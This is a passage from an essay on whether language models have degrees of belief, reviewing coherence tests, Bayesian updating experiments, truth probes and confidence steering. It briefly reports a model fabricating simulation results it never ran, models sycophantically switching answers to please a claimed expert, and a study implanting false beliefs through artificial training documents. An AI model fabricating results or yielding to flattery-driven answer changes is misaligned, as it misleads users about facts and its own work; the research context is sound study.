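Coherence also requires a model's current probability to match its expected future probability. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and treats a barometer as equally likely to fall or rise. It would change its probability of rain to 0.8 if the barometer fell and 0.4 if it rose, so its expected future probability is 0.6, not 0.7. A bookmaker can exploit this by selling the model a ticket on rain for 0.7 and buying it back at the model's new probability after the barometer moves. He also pays the model 0.2 for a bet that returns 0.4 if the barometer falls. He makes 0.7 − 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.1 if the barometer falls, and 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.1 if it rises. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that a 2024 study found language models breaking a rule of this kind in experiments with artificial data.

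Filbry and colleagues tested updating with invented proteins, so the models could not have memorised the answers. In one example, a measurement was about 29 times as likely for one protein as for a second, and practically ruled out two others. Since all four were equally likely at first, the correct probabilities were 97% and 3%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64% and 36% with its reasoning mode off, and exactly the right answer with it on. In harder problems that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made up the results without running one, but it came close to the correct probabilities when it could run code.

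These problems supplied the prior probabilities and the data, so a model could solve them as exercises about someone else's beliefs. The researchers also had models play Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They compared each model's probabilities with those implied by its own judgements about what the answers would be for each animal. With reasoning on, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Filbry and colleagues describe a similar test from Chacha Chen and colleagues' *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026). The test combines a model's own starting probabilities for four hypotheses with its own judgements of the evidence, then compares the result with the probabilities the model later states.

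In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave models passages that had nothing to do with the question. GPT-4o's average confidence in its answers to science questions fell from 92.5% to 86.1%. Irrelevant evidence should not change confidence in a proposition, but the drop may not show incoherence. The model could also change its answers, so the two averages may not measure confidence in the same propositions.

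Failures of updating matter less to a behaviourist than to a functionalist. Savage's axioms concern preferences at one time, so an agent with coherent preferences before and after the barometer reading has credences at both times, however strangely they change. For a functionalist, responding to evidence is part of what makes a state a credence. Gemma updated poorly when it answered without reasoning, which is therefore some evidence against attributing credences to it in that mode. However, it did identify the most likely protein and rule out the two that the measurement excluded.

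### People's mistakes and newer models

People also break the rules of probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to fit the stereotype of a feminist. People thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists have replicated this error, known as the conjunction fallacy, in many forms. Few would conclude that the people who make it have no degrees of belief about Linda, so a coherence threshold that excluded them would be too strict.

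*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5's probability judgements with those of Americans in an earlier study. Shortly before the 2020 election, the Americans had judged the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning various states, separately and in combination. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same task with the demographic profiles of 553 of the participants. Some people rated a combination of results as more probable than either result alone. GPT-5 sometimes rated a combination as more probable than one of the results, but never more probable than both, and its probabilities for opposite results almost always added up to 100%. The comparison is imperfect because the people answered before the election and OpenAI trained GPT-5 after it.

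A behaviourist who allows that these people have credences cannot cite GPT-5's incoherence on this task as a reason to deny that it has them. The case for treating Qwen's output probabilities as credences is weaker, because its probabilities for a claim and its opposite fell far short of the test that they add up to about 1. According to Li and colleagues, a leading theory of human judgement predicts that people's probabilities will pass this test.

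Newer models' probabilities are generally more coherent. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models' probabilities broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human mistakes. Imannezhad and colleagues report that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often committed the conjunction fallacy and that GPT-4 did so less often. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 have since come within two percentage points of coherence, on average, in Potash's harder test. Nobody has given all these models the same test, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

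Newer models are not always more coherent. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent of Potash's seven models, and GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Andrews and Sarkar's test. General ability seems to matter more than release date, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break the axioms less often. Reasoning improved coherence in Filbry's experiments, but Potash found that models that reasoned at greater length were no more coherent.

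Developers could also train models to be coherent. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a program that penalised them for every Dutch book it could make. The guaranteed profit from bets on a claim and its negation fell by a factor of about 100, but in half the runs the models' answers became uninformative. A model can avoid the penalties by giving every claim and its negation a probability of 0.5, whatever the evidence. Dragonevskiy prevented this by also penalising the models for poor calibration.

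## Measurements inside artificial systems

Some programs store probabilities that their programmers built in and can read directly, without inferring them from choices or answers. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) describe a program that faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The program gains 10 points if it opens the door with the reward and loses 100 if it opens the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which subtracts 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Once it opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

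The program keeps what engineers call a belief state, a probability for each way things might be. It starts with 0.5 for each door. One sound from the left raises its probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and a second raises it to

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97.

If the second sound had come from the right, the probability would have returned to 0.5. The program combines these probabilities with the payoffs.

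| Sounds so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 |
| One from the left | 0.85 | 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 |
| Two from the left | 0.97 | 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7 |

Listening costs only 1 point, so the program listens again at 0.85 and opens the right-hand door at 0.97.

### A probability or a tally

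The stored number does much of what a functionalist expects of a credence. It changes in response to evidence and combines with the payoffs to produce a choice. It can also lead the program to choose the wrong door, and about 3% of the doors it opens have the tiger behind them.

But a program can play the game equally well without storing a probability. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best long-run plan is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. A program that follows this plan only needs to store the difference between the two counts. If listening were right only 65% of the time, the program would have to wait for a difference of five.

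The two programs make the same choices in this game, but they differ when the payoffs change. Suppose we replace the tiger with a goat, and opening the goat's door loses only 1 point. After one sound, opening the other door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 1 = 8.35 points on average, and listening again would not raise this by enough to make up for the points it loses. The program with the belief state would open the door at once. The program with the tally would still require a difference of two until somebody rewrote its rule. Its designers, like those of Block's machine, worked out in advance what it should do.

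A tally can still carry the same information as a probability. Each extra sound on the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 0.85/0.15, so a left-right difference of one corresponds to a probability of 0.85 and a difference of two to 0.97. If engineers connected the tally to a planner that took account of the payoffs, the tally would pass Elliott's test just as the belief state does.

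Functionalists can reasonably disagree about whether this role is enough for credence. The program answers only one question and plays only one game, whereas the woman with the umbrella can also use her credence in rain to decide about picnics and bets. A natural view is that the program has at most a very limited kind of credence.

### What makes the number about the tiger

The same program could look for a leak in one of two pipes if the payoffs and its sensor's reliability were the same. Its number is about a tiger only because the programmers connected it to the game with the tiger. Nobody makes such a connection for a person or an animal, so philosophers have tried to explain in physical terms what makes a belief about one thing rather than another. Tang (2014) argues in *Intentionality and Partial Belief* that two well-known theories of this kind work for outright beliefs but not for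 credences.

Robert Stalnaker compares beliefs to tree rings. Under good conditions, a tree has ten rings only if, and because, it is ten years old. Similarly, a person believes that there is a pond nearby if she is in a state that, under good conditions, she would be in only if, and because, there were a pond nearby. Applied to the program, this theory gives the states of 0.85 and 0.97 for the left the same content, since the program, when nothing misleads it, reaches either one only if the tiger is on the left. The theory does not explain how the two states differ in strength.

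Ruth Millikan's theory explains what a state represents by what it helps an animal to do. A frog's visual state represents a fly because the presence of a fly is what lets the frog feed when it snaps. When the program assigns 0.97 to the tiger being on the left, it opens the right-hand door, which succeeds if the tiger is on the left. When it assigns 0.85, it listens, and listening works equally well wherever the tiger is. Tang makes the same point with an animal that is 70% confident that there is food to its right. It may still go left, because any food on the left would be much more nutritious.

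Tang objects to fixing this by matching credences with objective probabilities instead of with truths. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails. Someone who does not know which should be 50% confident of heads, but the physical chance of heads is already 0 or 1. The tiger is likewise already behind one of the doors. Requiring a credence of 0.85 to be right in 85% of cases works in the game as designed, but it would fail if a faulty randomiser always put the tiger on the left. The tiger would then be there every time the program reached 0.85, although the program would be no more confident than before.

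Tang thinks that functionalism and interpretationism suit credences better, because they identify a credence partly by the choices it produces together with desires. He does not claim to refute every causal theory, and he leaves aside those that begin with desires. His argument still matters for research on language models, because many researchers look inside a model for a state that accompanies true statements, as ten rings in a tree accompany an age of ten years. They might find such a state without finding anything that represents how likely a statement is.

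### Training a probe

Developers don't program belief states into language models, so researchers have to test whether training has produced them. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) shows that this can happen in small versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The researchers trained these networks to predict the next symbol from a source that switches between three hidden states. An ideal observer would use the symbols so far to assign a probability to each hidden state. The researchers could read these probabilities from the network's activations with a simple linear formula. The network had learned to encode them although its training rewarded only predictions of symbols.

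The researchers could check this result because they had designed the source and could calculate the correct probabilities. Nobody can do this for everything people write about, so researchers who study language models usually start with statements known to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, often at the last token. They then fit a probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. An algorithm adjusts the weights until true statements get high numbers and false ones get low numbers. The researchers then test the probe on statements they did not use to fit it.

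The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the probe works, moving along this direction leads from activations typical of false statements to activations typical of true ones. The probe receives only the activations, so its success shows that they contain information that distinguishes true statements from false ones, but not that the model uses this information.

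A probe may give a statement 0.7 because the model's activations are hard to classify, not because the model has a credence of 0.7. Similarly, a doctor looking at a blurred X-ray may be 70% sure that a bone is broken, though the bone is either broken or not. To find a representation of degrees of belief, researchers need evidence that the model's internal state itself varies with how likely the model treats the statement as being.

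### Accuracy and coherence

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition by degrees. Because a model gains nothing from winning a bet, they doubt that its behaviour is enough to reveal its beliefs, so they look inside it. Smolin and Wilder have since obtained much richer evidence from models' decisions, but that evidence could not show whether an internal state explains those decisions.

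Accuracy requires the state to be right where we would expect the model to be right. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes in 2023 that did well by this standard. But the statements they used contained no negations, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" could reduce accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Even with a better set of statements, a probe could still track something other than truth, because most well-established truths are also easy to verify online and widely believed.

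A test that measures only accuracy could also miss mistaken beliefs. Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, addressed this by trying to give models false beliefs. They tested whether an implanted claim affected the model's answers to related questions, survived challenges and was represented like genuine knowledge when measured with a probe. Prompting the model or directly editing its parameters did not achieve this. Training it on many artificial documents consistent with the claim often did, though claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile and could be distinguished from genuine knowledge with probes.

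To be coherent, the state must respect logic and probability, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used a version of this condition to find a candidate for belief without labelling any statements as true. They looked for a direction in the model's activations that gave a statement and its negation opposite values, but the method was less reliable when sentences contained negations. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that coherence alone is too weak a test for belief, since "most Westerners believe this" can follow much the same pattern as "this is true".

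Later work suggests that some of these failures depended on which layers researchers probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe trained on simple facts was almost perfect on similar facts from the fourth layer onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it misclassified nearly all negated statements. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. One explanation is that the early layers encode the association between "Paris" and "France", and later layers incorporate the "not".

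*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether probes rely on wording alone. It compared probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had published in 2023 with a classifier given the words but not the activations. Both were trained on comparisons of numbers, such as statements that one number is larger than another, and tested on translations from Spanish to English. The classifier was right 49% of the time and the probes 97%. But when the training statements all said "larger than" and the test statements all said "smaller than", the probes were right only 7% of the time for a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% for one with 70 billion. A probe that had learned to detect whether the larger number comes first would fail in this way.

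Those tests concern whether statements are true or false. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested whether probes give coherent probabilities, using 12 models and statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Their probes assigned each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither. They also probed conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". The probabilities were rarely perfectly coherent, but making them so usually took only a small adjustment, with a median between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject.

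This is some of the best evidence for coherent degrees of belief inside language models, but part of the coherence may come from the probes. The researchers trained the probe for conditionals on labels from a logical theory of conditionals, then measured coherence against a closely related theory. A probe that had learned the theory well could make the model look more coherent than it was.

### One representation or many

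Uniformity requires the same representation to work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition partly for practical reasons. A model that tracked truth in one way for geography and in another for arithmetic could still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use a probe trained on geography to find out what it believes about arithmetic.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the others. But nearly all the probes failed on what the researchers call sycophantic lying. In these cases, the model first answered a science or mathematics question, then switched its answer when it saw the question again with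 a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a different answer. The probes' ranking score for distinguishing these switched answers from ones the model had kept was about 0.55, where guessing would give 0.5.

A probe trained on all the kinds of cases together did much better. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some directions that track truth in general and others that track it only in particular subjects. A probe trained on a single subject may pick up a mixture of both, so its failure to transfer does not prove that the model has no general representation of truth.

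Some of the switched answers may be sincere, however. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics says that the answer is A, that is evidence for A, and the model may have changed its mind because of it. A truth probe should treat an honest change of mind like any other sincere answer, so in that case it would be correct not to separate the two groups. If a specially trained probe did find a difference, that would not show whether the switched answers were lies, because the activations may only record that the model has agreed with the user.

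### Information that a model uses

Use requires the state to help determine what the model does, in the way a belief would. Researchers can test this by changing the model's activations. In a method called steering, they add a fixed set of numbers to the activations to move them along a chosen direction, without changing the prompt or the model's parameters.

Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along their truth directions while it compared correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Steering along directions for particular subjects raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's by about 5% on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%, even though that direction was good for detecting truth across subjects. The general direction may be a useful combination of more specific signals that has no causal role of its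 own in producing answers.

Steering has had much larger effects in experiments on confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave the model Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They found a direction for confidence by averaging the activations for 25 questions on which the model was confident and subtracting the average for 25 on which it was not. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then used the direction to steer the model on 500 new questions.

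Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%. Electric current had a similar effect on how often monkeys chose a guaranteed reward. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as the steering moved from low to high confidence, as we would expect if it was answering questions it should have abstained on.

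It is less certain that the steering changed a credence. The researchers classed questions as confident by comparing the output probability of the best answer with that of abstaining, so the direction might represent an inclination to answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about 67% of the effect came from shifting confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26% from a change in the rule connecting confidence with abstention. But the model abstains when abstaining has the highest output probability, so their measure of confidence is very close to the choice it is supposed to explain.

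Experiments on models' stated confidence avoid this difficulty. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, showed Gemma a trivia question with its own answer and asked it to choose a description of its confidence, such as "almost certain". They took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and put them in the same place after a high-confidence one. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps in the other direction raised it. Control swaps between two answers with similar confidence did not produce these shifts.

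The model had already stored an assessment of its answer at the line break, before it reached the place where it had to state its confidence, and it later used this assessment in its report. Probes also showed that the assessment contained information about stated confidence that the output probabilities of the answer's tokens did not. For a mentalist, the assessment is a better candidate for a credence than anything the bridge principles offer, because it is an internal state that varies by degrees and affects what the model reports.

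The two experiments also show why it matters whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In the abstention experiment, a probe at the last token before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in the model's stated confidence. In the trivia experiment, steering the model at the corresponding point did not change its stated confidence. The tasks differed, since only the abstention task gave the model a list of answers to assess in advance. Still, a researcher who relied on the probe alone might have looked for the cause of the stated confidence in the wrong place.

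A credence should affect both reports and choices. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* comes closest to testing this. It examines the internal states of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 just after they answer a question, before any mention of abstaining. Those states already carried information about whether the model would later stand by its answer. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction derived from stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. The text stayed the same, so the link between reports and decisions cannot depend entirely on the model reading back its own words.

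The same experiments raise a doubt about what the state represents. It varied more with whether the model would abstain than with whether the answer was correct, and these two signals lay in nearly unrelated directions. The study therefore interprets stated confidence as a readiness to commit to an answer, which might depend on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely. Elliott's test could distinguish this readiness from credence. If researchers told the model that mistakes are very harmful, its readiness to commit should fall but its credence should not.

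### Whether an implanted belief lasts

A state can produce the right report and choice now but respond wrongly to new evidence. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. If both started with no idea of the coin's bias, both should now give heads a probability of 0.5. After one more head, the first should move to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51.

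Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call this difference the weight of a belief, and measure it by the number of new observations the belief is worth. They tested nine language models with coin problems of this kind. In two models with 8 billion parameters, steering could produce the same answer as a written record of tosses. But 16 new tosses removed the effect of steering, whereas an unrelated passage of similar length did not. Steering changed the models' predictions without giving them the stability that real evidence provides. In a model with a different design, the effect persisted.

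Even when the evidence was in the text, the models gave it the wrong weight. An ideal observer would treat a list of 64 tosses and a summary of its totals as equally strong evidence. The nine models gave the list as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, and the summary as much as 9 to 151. Larger models were no closer to 64. When a model first wrote down the totals as part of its reasoning, it gave both the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. Li and colleagues conclude that these models work out the weight of the evidence again from the text each time, instead of storing the evidence behind an answer. If so, a functionalist who wants a state that responds properly to new evidence may have to count the text as part of that state.

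Dies and colleagues measured stability in another way, by asking how often each of a model's apparent beliefs would survive if the model also accepted another statement it had not rejected. Suppose a model believes that Oslo is in Norway but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable than its belief that Paris is in France, even if it gives both the same probability. On average, beliefs survived in 88% of these combinations for cities, 71% for medicines and 74% for definitions.

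These figures helped to predict behaviour. The researchers matched beliefs that a model had given similar probabilities, then repeatedly challenged the model about them in conversation. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. This links the probe measurements to behaviour, but only as a correlation, because the researchers did not change a belief's stability to see whether the model then became easier to persuade.

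### Why a strict behaviourist sets these results aside

For a strict behaviourist, none of these measurements could show what a credence is. The program with the belief state and the program with the tally make the same choices in the tiger game, so within that game either both have the same credences or neither has any. Inspecting their internals would reveal how they work but nothing more about what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief do not require an internal representation, and they defend their conditions as a useful guide for studying language models, not as a definition everyone must accept.

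A behaviourist can use a probe, like a verbal report, to predict a model's choices, but would trust the model's bets if they conflicted with the probe. A mentalist faced with the same conflict would have to consider whether the probe had mismeasured the model's credence or the model had failed to act on it.

The two accounts also differ about what steering does. Suppose that, after steering, a model accepts bets on its answer that it used to refuse. The steering may have made the model more confident, or it may have made it give less weight to the consequences of being wrong. As with the market trader, both descriptions can fit every bet on the answer, in which case a strict behaviourist sees nothing further to investigate. A mentalist can compare the steered activations with those produced when the model reads good evidence for its answer, and with those produced when it reads that mistakes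 have minor consequences.
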